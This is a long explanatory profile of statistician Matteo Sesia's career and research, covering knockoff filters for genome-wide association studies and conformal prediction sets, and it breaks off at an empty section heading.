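# Matteo Sesia: Career and Research from Stanford Statistics to USC Marshall

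## Who is Matteo Sesia, and how did he come to USC Marshall?

Matteo Sesia is a statistician and tenured associate professor of data sciences and operations at the University of Southern California (USC) Marshall School of Business in Los Angeles. Part of his research is on variable selection, which means finding the variables, among many measured, that matter for an outcome, such as the genetic variants that influence a disease, while limiting false findings. Most of the rest is on measuring predictive uncertainty, or how far users can trust a machine-learning model's predictions.

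USC Marshall's faculty profile describes the common theme of his research as "distribution-free and model-agnostic inference". Distribution-free methods do not assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, and model-agnostic methods work with any machine-learning model. The label fits his work on predictive uncertainty better than his work on variable selection, because his genetic methods model the randomness in people's genotypes and leave unspecified only how the genotype affects the disease.

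### Three statistical terms

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that is rarely small when the hypothesis being tested is true. More exactly, if the hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value at or below any threshold *t* is at most *t*. Suppose we test whether a coin is fair, and ten tosses give nine heads. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 11 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is about 0.011. People often misread this as the probability that the coin is fair.

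Testing many hypotheses at once can produce many false findings. Suppose a geneticist tests 10,000 variants, of which 100 matter, and reports every variant with a p-value below 0.05. The list will include about 495 of the 9,900 irrelevant variants. Even if it also includes all 100 real ones, about 83% of it will be wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all the findings a procedure reports. If the procedure reports *R* findings and *V* of them are false, the rate is the expected value of *V*/max(*R*, 1), so an empty list counts as zero. If a procedure holds the rate at 10%, then on average over many repetitions of the study, at most 10% of the findings on a list will be false, though any one list can have a higher share.

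Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering the data points leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, because an ace followed by a king is as likely as a king followed by an ace. But they are not independent, because drawing an ace first makes a second ace less likely. Daily temperatures in Turin from January to June are not exchangeable, because they tend to rise.

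If 99 past patients and one new patient are exchangeable, the new patient's measurement is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest, whatever the distribution of the measurements. Conformal inference, the family of methods behind most of Sesia's work on predictive uncertainty, builds on this fact. It uses held-out data to attach a statistical guarantee to the output of any predictive model.

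### From Turin to Los Angeles

Sesia trained first as a physicist. In a CV dated 2 November, Sesia (2025) lists a bachelor's degree in engineering physics from Politecnico di Torino, Turin's technical university, in 2013, and two master's degrees in 2015. One was in the physics of complex systems, from the Politecnico and Université Paris-Sud, and the other was in statistics and applied mathematics, from the Collegio Carlo Alberto, a research and teaching institute in Turin. He studied the two subjects in parallel for years, as an older CV dates his membership of the Collegio's Allievi Honors Program to 2011–2015, starting two years before he finished his first physics degree (Sesia, 2024).

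He then went to Stanford University for a doctorate in statistics under Emmanuel Candès, who has since won the 2026 Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences, according to Stanford's Department of Statistics. In the summer of 2017, Sesia was a research intern at Adobe in San Jose. An Adobe patent from August 2021, which presumably grew out of the internship, lists him and Y. Abbasi-Yadkori as inventors. It covers a recommendation system built on linear stochastic bandits, algorithms that learn which item to offer by trying items and recording the response. From 2017 to 2019, he took part in Stanford's statistics consulting workshop, where doctoral students gave free help to researchers across the university, and he led it for one term.

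His 2020 thesis was titled *New methods for variable importance testing with applications to genetic studies*, but he was also writing about predictive uncertainty at the time. That year he and Candès published a comparison of conformal methods for quantile regression, and with Yaniv Romano they presented "Classification with valid and adaptive coverage" at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Predictive uncertainty later became his main subject. Of the papers dated after 2022 on his 2025 CV, only one, a preprint on local genetic associations, continues the thesis subject.

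On 27 January 2020 Sesia gave an invited seminar at Marshall's Department of Data Sciences and Operations. The timing suggests it was a job talk, and he also spoke at the University of California, Davis, and at Johns Hopkins that winter. In June 2020 he joined the Marshall department as a tenure-track assistant professor. The department has its own statistics group, which includes Yingying Fan and Jacob Bien, and Sesia teaches applied statistics, forecasting and data science to business students.

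In January 2023 he received a courtesy appointment, a secondary appointment without a separate job, in computer science at USC's Viterbi School of Engineering. In his last year before tenure, he held the Kenneth King Stonier Assistant Professorship of Business Administration. He received tenure in April 2025, and his computer science title rose to associate professor the same month.

A December 2025 copy of Sesia's homepage still lists him as an assistant professor, but his November 2025 CV and his Marshall profile both list the tenured post. In June 2026, the programme of the fifth Italian Meeting on Probability and Mathematical Statistics, IMPMS (2026), still listed him at USC, under both departments.

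### Prizes, grants and editorships

Sesia's thesis won the Jerome H. Friedman Applied Statistics Dissertation Award in 2020, an annual prize within Stanford's statistics department. The prize is worth $1,000, according to the department's *2026 Department Dissertation Awards* (2026). At Marshall he won the Dr. Douglas Basil Award for junior faculty, which the USC DSO Statistics Group reported in May 2023.

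Four outside grants have paid for much of the work since:

- The US National Science Foundation, the federal agency for basic research, gave him $160,000 for 2022–2025. One product is *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, a paper with his student Yanfei Zhou and L. Lindemann on bands that contain the whole future path of a moving object with a chosen probability.
- An Amazon Research Award in 2022 brought $70,000 and another $50,000 in computing credits. Amazon Science's *75 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* describes such money as unrestricted, and as meant to support one or two graduate students or postdoctoral researchers for a year.
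- Google gave him a Research Scholar Award of $60,000 in 2025. In a post of May 2025, Sesia describes the proposal as one on conformal inference for real-world machine learning.
- The bank Capital One supplied $84,000 in 2025 through USC's *Center for Responsible AI and Decision Making in Finance* (CREDIF), which opened in April 2024 with a $3 million gift from the bank. According to Capital One's *CREDIF spring 2025 AI awards & fellowship recipients* (2025), an advisory board selected six research proposals in that round, and his, on reliable predictions from imperfect financial data, was one of them.

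Of the $374,000 in cash, $214,000 originally came from companies. He also shared a $100,000 USC grant for research on generative AI in 2023–2024. Since 2024, he has consulted for a large pharmaceutical company on uncertainty in biomedical prediction.

Sesia won two prizes in 2025 at COPA, the Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications, a specialist meeting where he had given a keynote lecture the year before. Sesia (2025), in *COPA 2025*, reports that "Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring", written with Vladimir Svetnik, won best paper. It deals with patients whose outcomes are only partly known. "Conformal Classification with New Labels", written with Tianmin Xie, Ziyi Liang and Stefano Favaro, won one of the two best-poster awards. The same year, ICML, a general machine-learning conference, accepted two of his papers and chose one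 as a spotlight, placing it in the top 2.6% of submissions.

In 2025, he also became an associate editor of two long-established statistics journals, *Biometrika* in August and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* in November. Associate editors choose referees for submitted papers and recommend whether to accept them.

### Collaborators and students

While at Stanford, Sesia worked mainly with Candès, Chiara Sabatti, Stephen Bates and Romano, mostly on variable selection. Sabatti co-wrote seven of his journal publications between 2019 and 2022, all on genetic data or knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the variables, used as negative controls. Bates co-wrote three of the genetics papers and later "Testing for outliers with conformal p-values" (2023), which also addresses false discoveries, but in the detection of unusual data points.

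Sesia's collaboration with Romano spans both periods. They have written nine refereed papers together, from "Deep knockoffs" in 2019 to a method for outlier detection in 2025. Romano now works at the Technion in Israel, where he and his colleagues study some of the same problems independently of Sesia. *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), which Romano co-wrote, constructs lower bounds for patients' survival times. In right-censored data, some people leave observation before the event of interest, so only a lower bound on its time is known.

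Sesia and Svetnik (2024) address the same task in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, which became a spotlight paper at ICML 2025. Svetnik works at the drug company Merck, where Sesia had given an invited talk in February 2022.

Sesia's other later partnerships each have their own subject. He and Favaro write about sketches, which are compressed summaries of very large data sets used to estimate how often a given item occurred. Sesia had studied at the Collegio Carlo Alberto, where Favaro has held a chair, according to the Collegio's *Stefano Favaro enters prestigious editorial boards*. Edgar Dobriban joined them for one paper on sketches. Dobriban and Sesia also wrote a 2024 conference paper with six others on uncertainty in language models, the only entry on Sesia's list with language models in its title. Xin Tong is his main partner on noisy labels,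 meaning training examples that carry the wrong answer.

Sesia's doctoral students work almost entirely on conformal inference. Liang earned a doctorate in mathematics in 2024 and became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine. Liang wrote a paper with Sesia and W. Sun on detecting outliers when some labelled outliers are already available. Zhou and Xie were still doctoral students in Marshall's department in November 2025. One of Zhou's papers is on prediction sets (sets of possible answers that should contain the true one) that work equally well for different groups of people. Zhou was also the student fellow on the Capital One project. Xie is first author of a preprint on classification when new cases may belong to categories absent from the data. Two students in the mathematics department, Brian Fan and Reza Pishkoo, were also working with Sesia.

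### What he says the work is for

Sesia writes on his homepage that he wants to "precisely estimate the uncertainty of predictions" from deep neural networks and other sophisticated models. He also wants "assumption-lean methods" that draw reliable knowledge from data with very many variables.

The abstract that UC Irvine (2023) posted for Sesia's talk of 6 March 2023 explains the work on predictions. Neural networks already inform decisions in autonomous driving, medical diagnostics and business, where errors can have serious consequences, and their predictions are "easily prone to overconfidence". An overconfident model might assign 99% probability to answers that are right only 80% of the time. To address this, Sesia presented a method for assessing any classifier's predictions after training and a way to build conformal ideas into the training itself. CREDIF's *Selected Projects 2024-2025*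 applies the same reasoning to finance, where lenders use such models for credit risk and fraud detection, often with contaminated or changing data.

Sesia's Marshall profile, written in the third person, gives the broadest description of his aim, which is to develop methods that make "black-box models and modern AI systems more transparent, reliable, and scientifically defensible". A black-box model is one whose inner workings the user cannot readily interpret. Conformal methods make such a model transparent only in a narrow sense. They add a measured statement of how often answers of a given kind are right, but do not explain how the model reached them. A doctor or a bank can use that statement without understanding the model. A news search found no interview or statement by Sesia on AI risk or regulation.

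## How did his Stanford work find genetic variants without too many false discoveries?

A genome-wide association study compares people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions to find those that influence a disease or a trait such as height. At each position, called a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), one letter of the DNA commonly differs between people. The standard analysis tests each SNP separately for an association with the trait. But people inherit DNA in long blocks, so neighbouring SNPs are strongly correlated, and a SNP with no effect will show an association if it is close to one that has an effect.

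Larger samples worsen the problem because they make even faint correlations statistically significant. In *Rejoinder*, their 2019 reply to commentators in the journal *Biometrika*, Sesia, Sabatti and Candès expected that studies would soon be able to find an association for every SNP in the genome, which they called "an utterly uninteresting result".

In his doctoral work, Sesia therefore tested a stricter hypothesis. A SNP counts as irrelevant if it adds no information about the trait once we know all the other SNPs. A SNP that is merely near an influential one therefore counts as irrelevant, as long as the study measured the influential one.

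### The knockoff filter

Sesia's Stanford work built on knockoffs, a method that Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. *Panning for Gold* (2016; journal version 2018), by Candès, Yingying Fan, Lucas Janson and Jinchi Lv, extended the method to any number of variables and any relationship between the variables and the outcome. Fan and Lv already worked in the Marshall department that Sesia later joined, and Candès and Janson were at Stanford.

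They called the framework "model-X" because it models the variables, *X*, and not the outcome, *Y*. A conventional analysis instead assumes a formula for how the outcome depends on the variables and assumes little about the variables themselves. The model-X approach suits genetics because scientists understand how people inherit DNA much better than how DNA affects a complex disease.

The procedure has four steps:

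1. Build a knockoff copy of every variable without looking at the outcome. The copies must pass a swap test: exchanging any set of variables with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and copies unchanged.
2. Fit any predictive model to the originals and the copies together. Sesia's genetic studies use the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
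3. Give each variable a score *W*, the importance of the original minus the importance of its copy. With the lasso, importance is the absolute size of the coefficient.
4. Choose a target *q* for the false discovery rate, and find the smallest positive *t* for which (1 + number of *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*. Select every variable with *W* ≥ *t*.

Suppose *q* is 0.2, and at some *t* ten variables score at or above *t* while one scores at or below −*t*. The ratio is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, so if no smaller *t* qualifies, the procedure selects all ten. Because of the extra 1, at *q* = 0.1 the procedure selects either at least ten variables or none, even if no score is negative.

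The rule works because the sign of *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative for an irrelevant variable. Suppose we swap such a variable with its copy. The joint distribution of the variables and copies stays the same, because the copies pass the swap test, and the outcome depends on neither member of the pair once we know the other variables. The altered data set is therefore as likely as the original. But the swap turns *W* into −*W*, so the two signs must be equally likely. The signs for different irrelevant variables are also independent. About as many irrelevant variables will score above *t* as below −*t*, so we can use the count below −*t* to estimate the number of false findings above *t*, which we cannot observe. A variable that matters tends to get a high score, because its copy has no effect of its own.

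Simpler copies do not work. An identical copy passes the swap test, but it ties with its original and so leads to no discoveries. Shuffling each variable across people can produce false discoveries, which Sesia and colleagues illustrate with two correlated variables, only one of which affects the outcome. The irrelevant variable still correlates with the outcome because it correlates with the relevant one. Its shuffled copy loses that correlation, so the original will usually look more important than the copy and be falsely selected. A knockoff stays correlated with the relevant variable, so it has the same spurious association with the outcome as the variable it copies.

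### Copying a genome

In 2016, statisticians had a practical way to make exact knockoffs only for variables that follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Genotypes don't follow this distribution because a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given letter at each SNP. In *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models*, Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2017) found an exact method for hidden Markov models, which geneticists already used to fill in missing genotypes. *Biometrika* published the work in 2019 as "Gene hunting with hidden Markov model knockoffs".

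In a Markov chain, each value depends on the earlier ones only through the value just before it. In a hidden Markov model, we cannot see the chain, but each of its states produces a visible value with a certain probability. Sesia used a genetic version from a program called fastPHASE, which treats each chromosome as a mosaic of segments from a small number of ancestral patterns, 12 in his analyses. The hidden state at each SNP is the pattern that the segment comes from, and the visible value is the DNA letter.

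To copy a genotype, the algorithm first draws a plausible sequence of hidden states given the person's actual DNA. It then makes a knockoff of that hidden sequence, and finally draws new DNA letters from the knockoff sequence. The middle stage proceeds along the chromosome one SNP at a time. The probability that the copy takes state *s* is proportional to

*Q*(*s* | left neighbour) × *Q*(*s* | left neighbour's copy) × *Q*(right neighbour | *s*) / *N*(*s*)

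where *Q*(*b* | *a*) is the chance of moving from state *a* to state *b*. *N*(*s*) is the normalising constant from the previous draw, and corrects for the fact that the previous copy depended on the original state at this position. Because the formula involves only neighbours, computing time grows in proportion to the number of SNPs.

Real genomes do not follow a hidden Markov model exactly, so Sesia and his co-authors tested the method on real genotypes from 14,708 people, with simulated diseases that depended on 60 SNPs. The target false discovery rate was 10%, and the measured rate ranged from 4.0% for weak effects to 11.2% for the strongest, which is within the margin of error. The share of true effects that the method found rose from 12% to 72% as the effects grew stronger.

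They then reanalysed data on Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, from 1,917 patients and 2,996 healthy people. The new knockoffs gave 22.8 discoveries on average, compared with 18 for the normal-distribution knockoffs of Candès and colleagues and 9 in the original study. For triglycerides, a type of blood fat, they gave 2.8 discoveries, fewer than the 4 in the earlier analysis. Larger studies confirmed fewer of the findings than a 10% error rate would suggest, but those studies have also missed real effects, so the actual error rate is unknown.

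### Objections in *Biometrika*

Four groups of commentators responded to the published paper, and one of their main concerns was the model of the variables. If the model is wrong, the copies fail the swap test and the guarantee no longer holds. Sesia and colleagues replied that knockoffs are usually robust to such errors, and cited supporting simulations by two of the commentators, Jewell and Witten. They argued that the swap test is stricter than necessary to control errors for any one choice of score. But they acknowledged that a bad enough model produces too many false findings.

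When no good model exists, a neural network can learn to make the copies. *Deep Knockoffs*, by Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018, published in a journal in 2019), trains a network to produce copies from the variables and random noise. Training reduces the difference between the data before and after a swap, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares how similar points are within each of two samples with how similar they are across the two, and it is zero when the distributions match. Many generative models need a second network to evaluate the first one's output, and the two are hard to train together. The discrepancy measure makes the second network unnecessary. Training also makes the copies less like the originals, so that the method can tell them apart. However, the copies pass the swap test only approximately, and they take longer to compute. For genomes, the hidden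 Markov model remained the better choice.

Rosenblatt, Ritov and Goeman questioned how many real effects knockoffs could find, and proposed an example they considered clearly unfavourable to the method. Sesia and his co-authors simulated this example, with 500 variables in strongly correlated pairs, 20 of which mattered. Knockoffs found many more of them than ordinary regression combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate using p-values. However, the knockoffs in the simulation used the true correlations between the variables, which a real study would have to estimate.

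Another objection was that the results are partly random. Two people who analyse the same data will draw different copies and may report different SNPs. Running the method many times and publishing the list one likes best would break the guarantee. For Crohn's disease, Sesia and his co-authors ran it 100 times and reported every SNP cluster that appeared in at least 10 runs, as an informal measure of confidence. In the rejoinder they said that keeping only variables selected in at least half the runs often worked in experiments, but they had no proof.

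Other researchers later published a solution, with a proof, in *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022). Their method converts each run into e-values, which are non-negative scores that average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Averaging e-values over many runs preserves this property even though the runs share the same data, so the combined list still controls the false discovery rate, and it becomes more stable with more runs.

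### Half a million people

Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) introduced a method called KnockoffZoom in *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome*. They used it to analyse 591,513 SNPs from 350,119 unrelated British participants in the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 volunteers.

Some SNPs are so similar that no method could separate their effects, so KnockoffZoom divides the genome into blocks of neighbouring SNPs and tests whether each block adds information about the trait beyond the rest of the genome. It repeats the analysis at seven resolutions, from blocks about 226,000 DNA letters wide down to single SNPs. Wide blocks are easier to detect but less useful to a biologist. The error guarantee applies to each resolution separately, so it does not cover a list made up of the narrowest finding from each region.

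Sesia and his coauthors compared their results at a target false discovery rate of 10% with those of BOLT-LMM, a widely used program that tests SNPs one by one while adjusting for much of the rest of the genome. Because one real effect can make many neighbouring SNPs significant, they grouped BOLT-LMM's findings into clumps, and also counted them after merging nearby clumps.

| Trait | KnockoffZoom, widest blocks | KnockoffZoom, single SNPs | BOLT-LMM, clumps | BOLT-LMM, merged clumps |
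|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3,284 | 173 | 1,685 | 795 |
| Body mass index | 1,804 | 15 | 389 | 328 |
| Platelet count | 1,460 | 143 | 723 | 428 |
| Diabetes | 50 | 0 | 47 | 42 |
| Glaucoma | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The glaucoma result probably reflects KnockoffZoom's minimum of ten selections at this target. For the other traits, part of KnockoffZoom's advantage comes from a more lenient error criterion. BOLT-LMM's usual threshold limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, while KnockoffZoom allows about a tenth of its findings to be false. To separate the effect of the criterion from that of the method, Sesia and his coauthors simulated traits and used the true answers to set BOLT-LMM's threshold so that 10% of its findings were false, which no real study could do. BOLT-LMM then found about as many of the important regions as KnockoffZoom, but reported wider stretches of DNA.

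Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to BOLT-LMM's p-values, a cruder way to make BOLT-LMM more lenient, did badly. Sesia and his co-authors analysed height in 30,000 people and checked the findings against a BOLT-LMM analysis of 459,000. Of KnockoffZoom's 121 findings, 8 (6.6%) had no match in the larger analysis, compared with 203 of the 714 findings (28.4%) from the cruder method. The larger sample contained the smaller one, so this was a check for consistency and not an independent replication.

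The fastPHASE model suits unrelated people of similar ancestry, which is why the study left out so many participants. Two of the *Biometrika* commentaries had raised this limitation. If two populations differ in diet and in the frequency of many SNPs, those SNPs will be associated with blood fats even if they don't affect blood fats. Testing each SNP given all the others largely removes this problem, because the rest of the genome reveals a person's ancestry. But the copies must reproduce the ancestry too, or they will fail the swap test.

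In *False discovery rate control in genome-wide association studies with population structure*, Sesia, Bates and colleagues (2021) built knockoffs that account for ancestry and relatedness. Jonathan Marchini, who had written one of those two commentaries, was a co-author. Their model describes each chromosome as a mosaic of chromosomes, for example 100, from similar people in the data set. It can use a different set for each of a person's two copies of a chromosome, since the parents may have different ancestries. For relatives, the model finds long segments inherited from a shared ancestor and makes their knockoffs share segments in the same places.

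This let them use 489,000 people and 592,000 SNPs, including 136,818 people with close relatives in the data. In simulations with 4,000 influential SNPs, the method found almost as many of the important regions as BOLT-LMM did with the artificially chosen threshold, and located them more narrowly. BOLT-LMM found fewer with its usual threshold.

Such analyses have since become fast. *It's a wrap*, a 2026 paper in *Bioinformatics Advances*, describes a knockoff analysis of 26 UK Biobank traits that took less than 15 minutes per trait on a single processor.

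### Inheritance as an experiment

Even a perfect knockoff analysis shows only that a SNP or block carries information that the other measured SNPs do not. That information may come from an unmeasured variant nearby, or from a feature of people's surroundings that their measured DNA does not fully capture. The surest way to rule out outside causes is a randomised experiment, and Bates, Sesia and colleagues (2020) use a naturally occurring one in *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies*.

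A trio consists of two parents and their child. Each parent has two versions of every chromosome and passes on a mosaic that switches between them at random points. Once we know the parents' DNA, the child's DNA depends only on this random process. The family's diet, income, ancestry and neighbourhood do not affect the process, so they cannot create an association between the trait and the DNA that the child received from the parents.

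The Digital Twin Test simulates the random inheritance of DNA from parents to children. To test a region of the genome, it generates synthetic children of the same parents whose DNA differs from the real child's only in that region. It then measures how well the real children's DNA predicts their traits, and how well the synthetic DNA predicts those same traits. If the region has no effect, the real and synthetic scores are exchangeable, so a real score higher than all 99 synthetic scores gives a p-value of 0.01.

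The predictive model can come from a much larger study of unrelated people, which helps because trios are hard to recruit and a poor model makes the test less likely to find real effects. The test remains valid even if the model is poor. The p-values for separate regions are independent, which makes it simple to control the false discovery rate.

The older transmission disequilibrium test also uses the randomness of inheritance, checking whether affected children receive a variant more often than chance would predict. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population‐Sampled Parent–Child Trios*, an independent later paper, confirms that this is a valid test of causation. But the older test can flag a harmless SNP because of an influential one elsewhere on the same chromosome, whereas the Digital Twin Test attributes the effect to a specific region. Unmeasured variants within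 that region can still be the real cause. Exposures that alter the parents' eggs or sperm, such as radiation, could also disturb the randomness, although the authors expect this to have little practical effect.

### Later work at USC

Most studies do not have data on parents. In *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter*, Li, Sesia and colleagues (2021) instead look for associations that hold in every one of several environments, such as populations with different ancestries. Patterns of correlation between SNPs differ across populations, so a SNP with no effect may be correlated with an unmeasured influential one in one population but not in another. An association that appears in all of the populations is therefore more likely to be causal.

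Analysing each population separately and keeping the SNPs that appear on every list does not control the false discovery rate. Suppose populations A and B each yield 100 findings, of which 10 are false. If A's 10 false findings are real in B and appear on B's list, but only 10 of A's 90 true findings appear there, the lists share 20 SNPs, and half of them are not real in both populations. Pooling the populations does not help either, because a strong effect in one can produce a finding in the pooled data.

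The multi-environment filter combines the scores before selecting anything. In its basic form, a SNP gets a positive combined score only if the original scores higher than its copy in every environment. If the SNP is irrelevant in even one environment, its score there is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the combined score is positive at most half the time. Real effects become harder to detect as the number of environments grows, because the evidence must appear in each one. The filter therefore also has a version that requires an association in only a chosen number of environments.

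*Searching for local associations while controlling the false discovery rate* (Gablenz, Sesia and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite case, in which a variable matters only for some people. One SNP might affect only women, and another only older people. Researchers rarely know the right subgroups in advance. If they use the same data to choose promising subgroups and then to test them, they will find too many false effects. Using half the data for each step avoids this but makes real effects much harder to find.

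Their solution is to hide part of the information. For every person and every variable, the researchers flip a coin to decide whether to swap the original value with its knockoff. A machine-learning model can then search the data freely for subgroups, because the swaps hide which values are real. The researchers reveal the real values only for the final tests.

In simulations with 300 to 10,000 people, each of 10 influential variables affected a subgroup, typically about a quarter of the population. The method kept the false discovery rate near or below its 10% target, and the subgroups it reported matched the true ones more closely as the sample grew. Splitting the data revealed fewer effects, and using all of it twice without cloaking produced too many false findings. The ordinary knockoff filter found the variables but could not identify the subgroups they affected.

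The authors also applied the method to the genetics of waist-to-hip ratio in women and men in the UK Biobank. The method tests whether a variable has any effect in a subgroup, so it cannot show that a SNP has a stronger effect in women than in men if it affects both. A finding in women alone also doesn't prove that the SNP has no effect in men, because the test may have missed that effect. The final version, *Searching for Local Associations while Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* on 2 April 2026.

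## How do his methods measure the uncertainty of a model's prediction?

Most of Sesia's methods replace a model's single answer with a prediction set, which contains the true answer with a chosen probability, often 90%. In medical diagnosis, the set has one diagnosis for a clear case and several for a doubtful one, so a doctor can see how many are plausible, which a single answer wouldn't show.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal inference, also called conformal prediction, between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues later popularized it in the United States.

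### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled data in two. Train any model on one part and keep the other as calibration data.
2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model's output fits the true answer. If the model predicts a number, the score can be the size of its error.
3. Choose a coverage level 1 − *α*. With *n* calibration cases, set the threshold at the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1) rounded up.
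4. For a new case, score every possible answer and keep those whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and we have 99 calibration patients and want 90% coverage. Then *k* is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 mmHg, a new patient with a predicted pressure of 130 mmHg gets an interval of 118 to 142 mmHg.

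The guarantee follows from exchangeability. The interval contains the new patient's true pressure exactly when the model's error for this patient is no larger than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration error. This happens exactly when the new patient's error is among the 90 smallest of all 100 errors. If the 100 patients are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so this probability is 90/100. In general, coverage is at least 1 − *α* and, without ties, at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

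The argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration data, so the threshold is high and the intervals are wide, but they still contain the true value 90% of the time.

That 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new patients. A hospital has only one calibration sample, and the threshold it gives may be too low or too high. If the patients are independent and there are no ties, coverage with a sample of 99 patients has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 patients, it is about 0.3 points. In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) gives new proofs that the coverage from a particular calibration sample is close to its target with high probability.

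### Larger sets for harder cases

The blood pressure interval above has the same width for every patient, even if some are much harder to predict than others. A similar problem arises in classification, where a common rule kept every label whose estimated probability exceeded a single cut-off chosen on the calibration data.

Suppose half the cases are easy, with one label certain, and half are hard, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three labels. Keeping every label with a probability of at least 0.3 includes the correct label in 100% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. The average is the guaranteed 90%, but all the errors occur in the hard cases.

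If the true probability of each label were known, one could build a prediction set by adding labels from most to least probable until their probabilities reached a total of 0.90. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) adapts this procedure to a model's estimated probabilities, calibrating the threshold to allow for the model's errors.

Suppose the estimated probabilities of four labels are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.90. The first two probabilities sum to 0.85, which is below the threshold, and the first three sum to 0.95, which is above it. The method always includes the first two labels and randomly decides whether to include the third. It divides the excess over the threshold by the third label's probability, (0.95 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.5, and the result is the chance of dropping that label. If the estimates are right, coverage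 is exactly 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.90.

To calibrate the threshold, the method scores each calibration case by the lowest threshold at which its set would include the true label. This score equals the total probability of the labels ranked above the true one, plus a random fraction of the true label's own probability. In the example, if the third label is true, the score is a random number between 0.85 and 0.95. The method then sets the threshold as in split conformal prediction, so with 99 calibration cases it uses the 90th smallest score.

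If the model's probabilities are right, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both easy and hard cases, and the threshold is near 0.90. If the model is overconfident, the true label is far down the ranking more often than the probabilities imply, and the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.97, the set in the example would contain three labels 60% of the time and all four 40% of the time.

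When one label is certain, the randomisation makes the rule return an empty set one time in ten, because including the label every time would give more than 90% coverage. Simply leaving the randomisation out can be worse. A case whose true label is ranked last then gets a score of exactly 1, and if that happens in more than about 10% of calibration cases, the threshold is 1 and every set contains every label.

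### How well the adaptive method worked

Romano and his co-authors checked whether coverage held up for difficult kinds of cases as well as on average. They searched part of the test data for the slice with the worst coverage, considering only slices that contained at least a tenth of the cases. They then measured coverage in the same slice of the remaining test data so that the search would not bias the result.

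In simulations with ten classes, the older methods fell well short of 90% coverage in the worst slice, even using the true probabilities. The adaptive method reached 90% with the true probabilities and came close with estimated ones.

The table compares the split version of the adaptive method with the single cut-off on two real data sets, each with 100 repetitions. One task was to sort mice into eight classes from 77 measurements, with 500 mice for training and calibration together. The other was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, with 10,000 images for training and calibration. Set sizes are averages over the sets that contained the true label.

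| Data and model | Worst-slice coverage, single cut-off | Worst-slice coverage, adaptive | Labels per set, single cut-off | Labels per set, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, neural network | 83% | 89% | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Mice, support vector classifier | 80% | 89% | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Mice, random forest | 80% | 86% | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| Digits, support vector classifier | 87% | 90% | 1.02 | 1.46 |

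All of these methods averaged close to 90% coverage, so the average alone would not have revealed the difference between them. Better coverage in hard cases required larger sets. For the digits, the increase was small with a better-suited model, a neural network, which also gave 90% coverage in the worst slice with 1.07 labels per set. The paper notes that good coverage in one slice does not prove good coverage everywhere.

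Splitting the data leaves less for training, which matters with only 500 mice. A second version uses cross-validation, so every case is used for both training and calibration. With the random forest, it raised worst-slice coverage on the mice from 86% to 91% and cut the average prediction set from 1.54 labels to 1.36. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker, at slightly below 80% for a 90% target, but it usually covered at least 90% in the experiments.

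On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the prediction sets still contained nearly six labels on average after 10,000 images. The models were simple and used only a compressed version of each image. The sets were valid but of little use, because calibration cannot add information that the model lacks.

Later researchers have changed both the score and the target. *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) mentions refinements including regularisation, which penalises labels far down the ranking. This helps when there are hundreds of classes, since many tiny, unreliable probabilities can otherwise make the sets very long. Adaptive sets can also fail when a model is confidently wrong. If it gives 97% to the wrong label, the set will usually contain only that label. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust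 Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) aims to improve coverage in these cases.

### Shorter intervals for numerical outcomes

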